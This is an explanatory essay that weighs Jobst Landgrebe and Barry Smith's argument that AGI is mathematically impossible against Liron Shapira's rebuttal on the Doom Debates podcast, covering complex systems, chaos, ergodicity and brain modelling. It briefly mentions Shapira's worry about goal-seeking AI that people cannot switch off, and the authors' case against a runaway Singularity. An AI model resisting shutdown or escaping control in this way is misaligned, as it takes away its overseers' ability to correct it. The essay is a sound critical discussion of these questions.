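# Jobst Landgrebe's argument that AGI is impossible, and Liron Shapira's reply on Doom Debates

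## The argument, its authors and the Doom Debates episode

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed human intelligence in general, not just at single tasks such as playing Go. Much of the public debate about AGI is about when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the German scientist and entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to run its equivalent on a computer.

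On 4 September 2024 Liron Shapira, who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, replied on his podcast, Doom Debates. He played clips from an interview that Landgrebe had given to another podcast, Geopolitics and Empire, and responded to them without Landgrebe present.

### The people and the book

Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013. He is also a guest professor of AI at the University of Lugano, according to IAI's *Jobst Landgrebe*. Smith holds a chair in philosophy at the University at Buffalo and is best known for his work on ontology, the systematic classification of the kinds of things there are, which has practical uses in biomedical databases. Both men call themselves "fervent optimists" about narrow applications of AI.

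Shapira is much more pessimistic about the future. He gave his P(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, as "on the order of 50%" when introducing his debate with the economist Robin Hanson (*Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*). The stated mission of Doom Debates is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction from AGI" and to build the habits and venues for debating it well.

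Routledge published the first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, as Janna Hastings points out in *In Our Own Image* (2024). The revised second edition came out on 29 April 2025, according to the bookseller's record (Smith and Landgrebe, 2025). It adds a chapter on the limits of physics and extends the argument to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which are trained on text to predict what comes next. According to the publisher's description (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), the core argument "remains the same". Landgrebe and Smith have not softened their claim since then. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they describe it as "modal and universal": no machine will ever achieve AGI.

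### What kind of reply the episode was

The source interview, Geopolitics & Empire's *Jobst Landgrebe*, dates from 17 April 2024. The title on its page includes the claim that "Skynet" (the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films) "Will Not Become Self-Aware". Shapira's response, Doom Debates' *Jobst Landgrebe Doesn't Believe In AGI* (2024), is 88 minutes long. Shapira says near the start that this is his "first exposure" to Landgrebe, and he reacts to each claim as he hears it. At the end he concedes that the format is "one-sided" and invites Landgrebe to debate him on the show.

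Landgrebe and Shapira do not seem to have debated each other since the episode. The web page for Landgrebe and Smith (2022), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, lists dozens of interviews and reviews, including Shapira's episode, but no meeting between Shapira and Landgrebe. Landgrebe and Smith have debated other critics, defending the book against Noah Carl and Emil Kirkegaard in Aporia's *Debate*.

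Shapira was answering a spoken summary for a general audience, which matters for judging the exchange. In the interview Landgrebe says that to build an AI "you must have a model of how to do this", and then that complex systems such as the mind cannot be modelled mathematically. A listener could easily miss the step from needing a model of the machine to needing a model of the human brain. In the book Landgrebe and Smith connect the two with a separate premise, which barely comes up in the interview clips.

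Shapira in turn overstates the position when he reconstructs it as a demand for something like a low-level physical simulation of the brain, and Landgrebe was not there to correct him. The authors ask for a model that predicts the brain's behaviour well enough to engineer an AI from it, which need not mean tracking every particle.

### The argument step by step

The argument depends mainly on three terms. The first is AGI, which Landgrebe and Smith define as an AI that is at least as intelligent as human beings, or that can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as humans do. The second condition is a standard of performance, so on its face a machine could meet it regardless of how it works internally.

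A mathematical model is a set of equations or an algorithm that represents a system. Landgrebe and Smith use the term broadly to include neural networks, which they class as "implicit" models because an optimisation procedure sets their details using training data. They want models that can predict. They remark that one can describe in plain English how a parrot forages, but predicting what it will do requires a causal model, and that kind of model has to be mathematical.

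Emulating a system means reproducing its behaviour by reproducing the process that generates it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a weather forecast partially emulates the weather, and they accept that computers can partially emulate the human mind. But they think AGI would need more than a partial emulation. It would need a "synoptic and adequate" model (an adequate model for short), which covers the whole system and predicts it well enough to build an AI from. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, takes this to mean predictions "accurate enough for the task at hand", which is a lower standard than perfection.

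With those terms in place, the argument in the first edition's foreword goes as follows, in paraphrase but with the authors' own labels:

- A1. Building an AGI would take technology at least comparable to human beings in intelligence.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1. Emulating a system's behaviour in software takes a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
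- B2. Nobody can build mathematical models of this sort for complex systems.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, C must also be true. According to the premises, AGI would require an emulation (A1 and A2), the emulation would require a predictive model (B1), and no such model can be obtained (B2 and B3). To refute the argument, a critic therefore has to find a false premise.

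Some of them leave little to dispute. A1 restates the definition of AGI, if coping as well as a human counts as intelligence. B1 is almost part of what the authors mean by emulation. B3 is hard to reject given their technical definition of a "complex system" as one that has energy flowing through it, has interacting parts and can acquire new kinds of element. In the interview, Landgrebe gives the example of bacteria, which can pick up new genetic material and with it resistance to an antibiotic.

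Landgrebe and Shapira disagree mainly about B2 and A2. Shapira answers B2 by saying that engineers routinely make good use of imperfect models of chaotic systems, such as the air around a wing. On A2, he says that the lack of a detailed copy of the brain is not what is holding back superhuman AI.

If B2 is false, the argument no longer rules out building AGI by modelling the brain, though doing so may still be very hard. If A2 is false, the conclusion does not follow even if B2 is true, since somebody might build an AGI that works in some other way.

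The authors and their publisher give A2 surprisingly little space when they summarise the case. The jacket copy gives "two specific reasons" for the impossibility of AGI: that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system (B3), and that such systems resist mathematical modelling (B2). Taken alone, these reasons show at most that nobody can copy a human mind into a computer. The foreword states A2 but defends it only in a parenthesis pointing to later parts of the book, where the authors consider and reject other strategies. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) admired the book's research but was unconvinced, partly because of the related question of how many of the brain's processes one would have to emulate to get intelligence alone.

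### In what sense impossible

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". A thing is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it takes in. A thing is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. Here they cite the physicist Edward Purcell's scallop theorem, about swimming in very viscous fluids, and get it slightly wrong. They write that no swimmer of any type can make headway in such a fluid. Purcell's result covers only swimmers whose stroke looks the same run forwards or backwards, like the opening and closing of a scallop; bacteria get around perfectly well by rotating their tails. (It is a small slip, but a cautionary one in a book of this kind, since it turns a proof that one method fails into a proof that every method does.)

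They mean that AGI is mathematically impossible. A problem is impossible in this sense if mathematics rules out a solution, however good the data, the hardware or the people working on it. The classic example is the halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

The book probably does not meet that very high standard. Landgrebe and Smith have no theorem for B2 comparable to Alan Turing's result about halting, which he proved from a precise definition of computation. They argue from the properties of complex systems, go through the available modelling techniques to show where each fails, and add that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg despaired of the same task. William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this shows only a practical impossibility, relative to the mathematics now in use.

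The argument in Landgrebe and Smith's latest paper seems closer to Rapaport's version than to the halting problem. They say that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system, and they write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They do not regard the system's dynamics as uncomputable once known.

Their favourite comparison is with a perpetual motion machine. One can always say that future physics might permit one, but nobody should plan on it. Likewise, they argue, one can always say that future mathematics might capture the mind, but that would take discoveries more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of the calculus. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022).

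The comparison with a perpetual motion machine makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Such a machine would contradict well-tested laws, starting with the conservation of energy, but Landgrebe and Smith name no law that an AGI would contradict. They argue that no known method would produce one, and they give reasons to think that the known methods can't be extended to do so. That can justify a good deal of pessimism about a research programme, but missing methods are sometimes found, as when Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus, so it doesn't justify the claim "not ever". Landgrebe and Smith apply that claim to more than human-level machines, denying that anyone could engineer even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

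### From no AGI to no Singularity

The authors extend their argument to the Singularity, the supposed point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. They argue that the Singularity would require an AI able to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself (D1). At least in the early stages, that AI would need human help, so it would have to communicate persuasively with people in pursuit of a series of very complex goals (D2). Only an AGI could do that (D3), so the Singularity would require an AGI (D4). Since AGI is impossible, they conclude, the Singularity is impossible too (E).

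This conclusion depends on C, so it is no stronger than C, and it also requires D3. It does not rule out disasters that involve no AGI in the authors' sense. Ragnar Fjelland took that position in "Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world", a paper for a symposium on the book.

In the interview, Landgrebe says people fear AI because they mistakenly believe it could become conscious and have a will. Shapira replies that consciousness is not "load-bearing" for his side. He worries about software that is very good at working backwards from a goal and that people cannot switch off.

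### Religion and transhumanism

A good part of the episode is about God. The interviewer brings the subject up, saying that only God can access a person's soul and that no technology ever will. Shapira takes this as a "God of the gaps" argument, which places God in whatever science has not yet explained and so has to retreat each time science advances. He says brain scanners can already detect something of what a person is picturing, so the argument must now place the soul somewhere deeper. He speculates that the absence of human-level AI may be a "support pillar" for some believers' faith, but adds that he does not want to psychoanalyse anyone in particular.

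Landgrebe tells the interviewer that he is a Christian and talks about the soul in private, but that he keeps theology apart from science and the book contains no theological argument. Later he argues that the human need for religion does not go away, and that people who have lost traditional religion find a replacement. He considers transhumanism, the project of using technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits, to be one such replacement. Shapira calls this "projection". He says that he is a transhumanist himself, and that he has preferences about the future rather than a need to replace a lost religion. He adds that his five-year-old has so far shown no yearning for a substitute God.

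The book supports what Landgrebe says about theology, and no premise from A1 to C mentions a soul. Landgrebe and Smith start from the view that the universe consists of matter and that everything in it, including conscious people, is subject to the laws of physics. In 2026 they called their position a version of "strict materialism". Shapira, who describes himself in the episode as a "physical materialist", could agree with most of that. The two men disagree about how well mathematics can model a physical brain.

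Suspicion about motives can be reasonable when we have to take someone's word for something. But the premises here are in print, and whether C follows from them is a matter of logic, which does not depend on anyone's religion. Landgrebe might want AGI to be impossible because of his faith, and Shapira might be drawn to apocalypse for reasons of his own, but neither motive would make B2 or A2 more or less likely to be true. Shapira says it would be better to put the religious labels away and argue "on the object level". He is right, though he does not always do so himself.

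## Whether complex systems can be modelled mathematically

Premise B2 is that nobody can build a predictive mathematical model of a complex system. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what counts as a complex system and how good the predictions have to be.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems in their book. In paraphrase, following Simon:

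- The system evolves. Elements come and go, and new kinds of element can appear.
- Its elements interact differently depending on their kind, as proteins do in a cell.
- All four basic forces of physics typically act in it together.
- It is driven, meaning that a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- It depends on context, so its boundary and the states open to it keep changing.
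- It is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states do not predict its path.
- It is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially.

Landgrebe and Smith call the opposite of a complex system a logic system, one whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they say that everything engineers build, including neural networks, is a logic system.

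The authors hold that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex, which is a very low bar. They count the solar system, considered purely as a gravitational system, as a logic system. Yet the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with errors growing nearly threefold about every five million years, and astronomers still predict eclipses centuries ahead. So a system can have one of the properties and still be predictable for most purposes.

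Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, has a different worry about the definition. At one point the book describes complex systems as systems that nobody can model reliably enough for use in technology. That makes B2 true almost by definition, but then B3, the claim that the brain is a complex system, needs much more support. He adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite here, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, rejects the view that complex systems will never be understood and calls them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith reply that the word refers to algorithms running in nature, whose laws we can't work out. They may be right about what the word means, but that doesn't account for the textbook's optimism.

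### New kinds of element

The phase space of a system is the set of all states it can be in, with one coordinate for each quantity that can vary. A pendulum needs two, for its angle and its speed. Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems have no fixed phase space. A child who learns to swim, for example, can now vary in ways she couldn't before, and a model built on the old coordinates can't represent them. Landgrebe makes the same point in the interview, and Shapira admits it confuses him.

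To take Landgrebe's example of bacteria, suppose a model tracks only their number and the dose of an antibiotic that kills 90% of them every hour. The model predicts that a million bacteria will fall to one after six hours. But if the last one has picked up a resistance gene and its line doubles every half hour, there will be about a million again ten hours later. The model is accurate until resistance appears, but it can't predict the regrowth because it has no variable for resistance.

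Modellers can add the coordinate afterwards, and people who study drug resistance include it from the start. A changing phase space rules out a model that never needs revising, but B2 makes a stronger claim than that. The coordinates also depend on the level of description, as the 2021 paper accepts. For example, a new gene is a new kind of thing in a biological description, even though it is made of the same kinds of atoms that a physical description already includes.

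Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer to this if one combines several of their works. A description in terms of genes, people or opinions is manageable, but the kinds of thing it has to include keep changing. Describing the system in terms of particles avoids that problem, but nobody can complete the description, because it would require the starting state of every interacting particle. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith put the number of these in a human brain at roughly 10²⁶.

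There might be a useful level in between, and Shapira thinks neurons provide one. A neuron fires when its input crosses a threshold, so he expects small disturbances in its chemistry or energy supply to make little difference, as with voltages in a digital chip. This is plausible for the firing itself but less clear for the connections between neurons, whose strength varies by degrees and changes with learning.

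The authors object that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that its electrical activity resembles turbulence. The claim about blood is mostly wrong, since blood flows smoothly through the tiny vessels that feed neurons. Their claim about electrical activity is harder to dismiss, but they would still have to show that thinking depends on the fine detail of that activity.

The evidence from simple organisms is mixed. Shapira says that we simulate other animals better and better without any major problems. But the reviewer in Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that biologists had mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still couldn't model its behaviour. Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, repeats the book's claim that nobody can model even an archaeum, a primitive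 single-celled organism, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it. However, Markus Covert's group at Stanford had already published a computer model of a whole bacterium with 525 genes in 2012. The model was far from perfect, but it suggests that whether a cell can be modelled is a matter of degree.

### Ergodicity and a losing bet

Landgrebe's main example in the interview is a glass of water. When the glass stands still, a sample from anywhere in it has the same composition. When he shakes it and air gets in, every sample is different, and he says there is no pattern left to find. He calls the still water ergodic and the shaken water non-ergodic.

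A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over many copies, so a long record of the process is a good guide to its future. The shaken glass isn't a very good illustration, because irregular behaviour can still be ergodic. Turbulence researchers commonly assume that, in a steadily stirred flow, the average over time at one point matches the average over many copies of the flow.

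The 2026 paper has a cleaner example, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's stake is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average over many players grows by 5% a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss together multiply his stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so in the long run his stake shrinks by about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few very lucky ones pull up the average.

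This process is non-ergodic, but a single formula models it exactly. After *n* rounds with *k* wins, the stake is 100 × 1.5ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ dollars. The growth rate of the stake (the change in its logarithm) is even ergodic. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not prevent a process from being modelled mathematically.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and say that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems". Presumably they would add that here we know the rule and it never changes, whereas in a complex system we have to infer the rule from samples, and it may change while we do so. That is a serious difficulty. Suppose a casino lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 45%. A player who can only watch the results needs about 400 rounds to distinguish the change clearly from luck. If the odds change every 100 rounds, he will never catch up, but if they change every 10,000, he easily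 will. Whether we can model such a system therefore depends on how fast the rule changes compared with how fast we can learn it, and we can't determine that just from knowing that the system is non-ergodic.

The paper applies the same idea to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on sample data. That average reliably estimates the error in actual use only if the samples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Where the distribution has shifted, the authors say, a low training error provides "no guarantee as to future performance". This is correct, but they then conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a model will fail, and how badly it does after a shift has to be measured.

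### The Game of Life

Landgrebe says that complex systems are "in a way patternless", while mathematical models "always need repetitive patterns". Shapira offers Conway's Game of Life as a counterexample. It is a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A grid following these rules can keep producing new patterns without ever repeating, and a large enough grid can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

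This refutes Landgrebe's statement as he put it. A system's rules can have the regularity needed to model it, even when its behaviour looks irregular. An observer could work out the rules by watching, because each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours, which gives just 2⁹ = 512 cases.

But the observer would have to know that only the neighbours matter, and the rules would have to stay the same. Shapira's example therefore leaves Landgrebe with a narrower claim, that we could find no such rules for the brain.

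Simon goes further than Shapira, suggesting that the Game of Life arguably has all seven properties of a complex system and that neural networks show many of them during training. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can produce output resembling a complex system's without becoming complex itself. That may be so, but it does little to support B2, which is about prediction, since a model can help predict a hurricane without itself being a complex system.

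### Chaos and useful forecasts

If errors in a chaotic system grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) per unit of time, an initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 units. Predicting 100 units ahead would require a starting error of no more than about four parts in 10⁴⁴.

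Rapaport quotes a passage in which the book argues that, because of this kind of growth, even an approximation of a complex system is "predestined to fail". He takes the passage to be about how long the computation would take, but this seems to be a misreading, since it is the error that grows. Shapira accepts that chaos sets limits, and says that even a superintelligent AI might struggle to predict the weather five years ahead.

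Averages may still be predictable when individual events are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day in five years' time, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Simon similarly argues that we can have good models of how hurricanes behave in general, even if we may be unable to predict to the square mile where one will make landfall. Landgrebe and Smith call climate models "never accurate", and in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* they dismiss the idea of reliable climate predictions for the next 100 years. Climate models could be wrong for many reasons, but chaos in the daily weather is not enough to show that they are.

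One can also keep measuring, as forecasters do when they restart their models with new observations several times a day. Shapira mentions SpaceX's rockets, which land upright in chaotic air. They can do this because they correct their course all the way down, so they never have to predict the air very far ahead.

Landgrebe's favourite example is turbulence. He retells the story that Werner Heisenberg expected God to be able to explain relativity but not turbulence, though Astral Codex Ten says only that Heisenberg "is reputed to have said" this. Shapira responds with the example of a wing. More computing power improves a simulation of the air around it, and designers mainly want to know the lift and drag, which are averages over many eddies.

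Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that an aircraft designer can choose a shape that keeps the airflow predictable, while someone modelling the brain has to take it as it is. Shapira's answer is that natural selection can only preserve genes whose effects are fairly consistent from one generation to the next, so the parts of the brain that matter for survival must be predictable, and that scientists can model whatever selection can pick out. This is a good reason to expect order in the brain, but it doesn't follow that scientists can model that order, because selection works by trial and error, without a model.

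Weather forecasting by machine learning is a difficult case for Landgrebe and Smith, who count the weather as a complex system. They say that samples from non-ergodic processes are "never representative" and that this systematically prevents statistical modelling. Yet in February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network trained on decades of past weather alongside its physics-based model. It reported that the network did better on many measures, by up to 20%. Landgrebe and Smith can still call the forecast a partial emulation, as they did in 2023, but then the dispute is about how much a partial model can leave out and still serve its purpose.

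### Height, intelligence and thousands of genes

Landgrebe says that intelligence depends on so many places in the genome that nobody can know what to change to raise it. He says the same of height, and insists that we will "never understand" how such factors interact. He makes an exception for single-gene diseases such as haemophilia, where doctors can select an unaffected embryo. Shapira replies that geneticists could certainly make people somewhat taller, and that a trait with a thousand causes is hard but not impossible to model.

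Landgrebe says that a huge number of loci explain only 70% of the variation in intelligence, and Shapira repeats the number as "80,000" genes. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the number can't refer to genes. The 70% looks like an estimate from twin studies, which compare relatives without identifying loci. Known loci explain far less of the variation. For height, Landgrebe speaks of tens of thousands of loci, which is roughly the right scale. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues linked 12,111 genetic variants to height, using data from 5.4 million people.

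Shapira says that the naturally selected genetic difference between our brains and those of other apes is "maybe a megabyte". At two bits per DNA letter, that is four million letters. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters. Roughly half of those changed on the human side, and most of those changes probably do nothing, so a megabyte is a reasonable guess. But the size of the difference is a poor guide to how hard it is to decode. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit into a sentence, yet there is no general shortcut for predicting what a given grid will eventually do.

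Shapira is right on the main point, because one can predict a trait without knowing what causes it. Yengo's variants account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, although nobody knows what most of them do. Breeders have worked this way for centuries. Their standard formula, which needs no causal model of any gene, multiplies the heritability of the trait by the parents' advantage to predict the change in the next generation. If the heritability of height is 0.8 and a group of parents is on average 5 cm taller than the population, their children should be about 4 cm taller.

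But the same study also gives Landgrebe some support, because the variants account for only about 10–20% of the variation in people of other ancestries. A rule learned from one population works much less well in another, which is the kind of failure he and Smith warn about.

### No known method, or no possible method

Rapaport divides B2 into two claims, the "Epistemic Cannot", that there are no currently known mathematical methods for modelling complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot", that there can't be any. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, but Rapaport quotes them as saying that modelling the central nervous system is impossible "using any existing form of mathematics". They also grant that mathematicians will discover new types of model. Rapaport calls their reliance on Feynman and Heisenberg an appeal to authority.

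Rapaport contrasts the book with the halting problem proof, which supposes that some program can determine whether any given program will halt. One could then write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will halt, then does the opposite. That is a contradiction, so no such first program can exist, whatever methods people invent. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from supposing that somebody has an adequate model of the brain.

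In their 2024 reply to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith denied that they had ever asked for a perfect emulation. They said that we have no idea how to emulate even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation, at any level of exactness. They located the limit in the foundations of our mathematical skills, which they said are almost certainly biological and let us describe only regularities. This is a strange defence of the book, because a biological limit on human mathematics would be a shortcoming in human brains, and they expressly exclude such shortcomings from what they mean there by mathematical impossibility.

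Landgrebe and Smith deal with two other arguments against B2 in their October 2026 paper. One uses the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. They correctly reply that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, which a changing system may not have.

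The other argument relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, and so presumably a brain. The authors answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could supply the equations and starting conditions. Both points are fair. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either, and a machine that did what one person's brain does would be enough for AGI.

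Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known, which seems to answer Rapaport's question against them. If a computer could run the model once somebody had it, mathematics does not rule the model out, and their argument becomes a prediction that nobody will ever find it. They may well be right that nobody is close to a complete model of a human brain. But in 2021 they wrote that suitable methods "may, of course, be developed in the future" if mathematics and physics are fundamentally transformed, which is hard to square with "not ever".

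## Whether AGI requires a model of the brain

If B2 is true, nobody will ever have an adequate model of the human brain. That would make AGI impossible only if A2 is also true, and emulating the brain is the only way to build AGI. Whether A2 is plausible depends first on what counts as emulation.

### Emulation, simulation and training

Rapaport says in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any process. Emulation also copies the process, perhaps down to the data structures. For example, a pocket calculator simulates a child doing long multiplication, while a program that works digit by digit and carries the tens, as she does, comes closer to emulating her.

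Engineers can also train a system to do a task without knowing how people do it. They choose a measure of success and a network with adjustable settings, and an optimisation procedure changes the settings until the network scores well enough on that measure. The finished network may work differently from a person and make different mistakes.

Landgrebe and Smith define emulation rather loosely in the book, saying in a passage Rapaport quotes that its aim is "to mimic behaviour", without mentioning the process behind it. A2 and B1 are plausible on different readings of the term. If emulating the brain means copying how it works, B1 is reasonable, since engineers can hardly copy a mechanism they can't describe. But then A2 excludes every machine that reaches intelligence in some other way, and that needs an argument. If emulating the brain means matching what people can do by any means, A2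 is close to a truism, but B1 is doubtful, because engineers train networks to do things that nobody can write equations for.

Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the trained network is itself an "implicit" model. That defends B1 against the objection. But B2 must then mean that no training process could find a good enough network, and facts about the brain alone can't establish that.

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith explain why they start from human beings. The AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel had defined general intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and held that it need not involve an accurate simulation of human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith object that a roundworm would then be intelligent, since it manages to reproduce sexually in a compost heap. They are right that the definition is too loose.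 But people can set the standard for a machine without supplying its design, just as James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower without modeling them on horses.

### How close a copy

At the end of the Doom Debates episode, Shapira says Landgrebe might have a point if somebody were "hellbent" on a "quark for quark" copy of the brain. B1 is much less demanding, since an adequate model can be approximate.

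Some passages go further. Rapaport quotes one in which Landgrebe and Smith say that we can't explain "which cells and molecules are involved in what way" in producing a memory. In another, they say that explaining how mind and body are related would mean understanding every cell, and every constituent of a cell, that contributes to consciousness, and doing this for individual people, not for people in general. Explaining how a particular brain produces a particular mind is a different task from building something intelligent, and Rapaport reasonably asks why an AGI would need any of this. He points out that human intelligence covers a wide range and that a machine only has to fall within it.

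In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that the whole system has to function, because even partial disturbances, such as those from psychoactive drugs, impair the brain. This is weak evidence, because surgeons have removed or disconnected half the brain in children with severe epilepsy, and many of those children still learn to talk and go to school. Brain damage also shows at most what a brain needs, so it can't establish that AGI requires a model of the brain.

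### Is the brain digital?

Shapira compares neurons to a digital chip because he thinks the brain is "fundamentally digital" and doesn't store information in the "hundredth decimal place" of a firing threshold. He sees no reason why evolution would have produced anything more complicated.

Neuroscientists would dispute the word "digital". A nerve impulse is all-or-nothing, but its timing varies continuously, and in some systems, such as barn owl hearing, tiny timing differences carry information. Most neurons in the retina pass on graded voltages instead of impulses. Connections between neurons often fail to transmit, and chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole regions respond. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, traces the idea of analogue computation in the brain back to 1951.

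Shapira's argument can work even if the brain isn't digital, as long as noise swamps the finer detail, because a digital computer can represent a continuous quantity down to the level of the noise. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that connections in one part of a rat's brain come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) per connection. If the human brain has 100 trillion similar connections, recording all their sizes would take about 59 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

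But this suggests only that a computer could hold and run such a model, which Landgrebe and Smith don't dispute. They deny that anybody can obtain one. Tolerance of noise lowers the precision that a scan would need, but researchers would still have to find out how to measure 100 trillion connections in a living brain, and what rules those connections follow as they change.

A network of robust parts can still be unpredictable. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that a single extra impulse in one neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra impulses among the neurons it connects to. Nobody could predict the exact pattern of firing in such a network for long. The rat can still function, and London's group concluded that its cortex probably relies on average firing rates, which survive such disturbances. So the brain may work in a way that doesn't depend on the details nobody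 can predict.

Simon makes a similar point by distinguishing types from tokens. A token is one particular thing, such as your brain, and a type is a kind of thing, such as a system with human-level intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that brains are sometimes chaotic, and that nobody could therefore build a copy of him guaranteed to make all the same choices. He says some modelling and imaging work supports the claim about chaos. But an AGI only has to be an example of the type. He adds that someone who didn't know an artificial neural network's settings couldn't copy it exactly either, and nobody concludes from this that the network isn't computing.

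Simon's analogy is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It forced beats onto a grid and couldn't reproduce the small irregularities of a human drummer, but people still made music with it. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that what a computer leaves out of the brain is what makes the brain intelligent, just as a sceptic of the drum machine would have to show that the missing irregularities were what made drumming music. This removes one argument that a computer can't be intelligent but, as Simon admits, doesn't prove that it can.

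### Evolution had no model

An experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s gives another reason to doubt Shapira's claim that scientists can model whatever natural selection can build. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He tested random designs on a real chip, bred new ones from the best, and repeated this for several thousand generations. The final circuit did the job almost perfectly, but he couldn't fully explain how. A few of its components had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when he disabled them.

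The same experiment is stronger evidence against A2. Thompson had no model of the circuit he was looking for, only a way of scoring attempts. Natural selection produced human intelligence with even less. So intelligence can arise without anyone first modelling it, and the question is whether people can set up a process that produces it in a machine.

Summarising their book in a 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine can't evolve because its engineers design it with a fixed phase space, whereas evolving organisms have no fixed phase space. They add that nobody could engineer an evolutionary process, since nobody has a mathematical account of how evolution works.

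Neither reason is convincing. Thompson's chip had a fixed set of possible configurations, and selection still produced one he hadn't thought of. A large computer has vastly more. A person can also run a selection process without a theory of where it will lead, as dog breeders did long before anyone knew about genes. Landgrebe and Smith could more safely argue that evolution took billions of years and an entire planet, and that a circuit for telling tones apart is a long way from a mind. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will breed an AGI from scratch, but it doesn't show that the method in A2 is the only one.

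In the interview, Landgrebe says that even an AI made from living organisms would require a model. The 2024 reply is less consistent. He and Smith repeat that engineers can build a device to specification only if a mathematical model predicts its behaviour. A few pages later, they say that testing a machine need not involve mathematics, and that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow down a car. They also mention having children as one way to create intelligence without mathematics. They quote Landgrebe comparing the design of deep neural networks to alchemy, because researchers try different arrangements until one works. If engineers build tyres and neural networks this way, they can build useful things they don't fully understand.

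Walid Saba, an AI researcher, raises a related objection in his otherwise admiring 2022 review of the book. He points out that one can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs. There may be no general way to predict what it will do, but it runs on an ordinary computer. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that such a program is still a logic system, since it follows explicit rules. In that case, engineers can build a logic system without being able to predict what it will do.

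### Ladders and rockets

Rapaport compares the argument to saying that no one can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. It's true that no ladder is long enough, but people can get there by rocket. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

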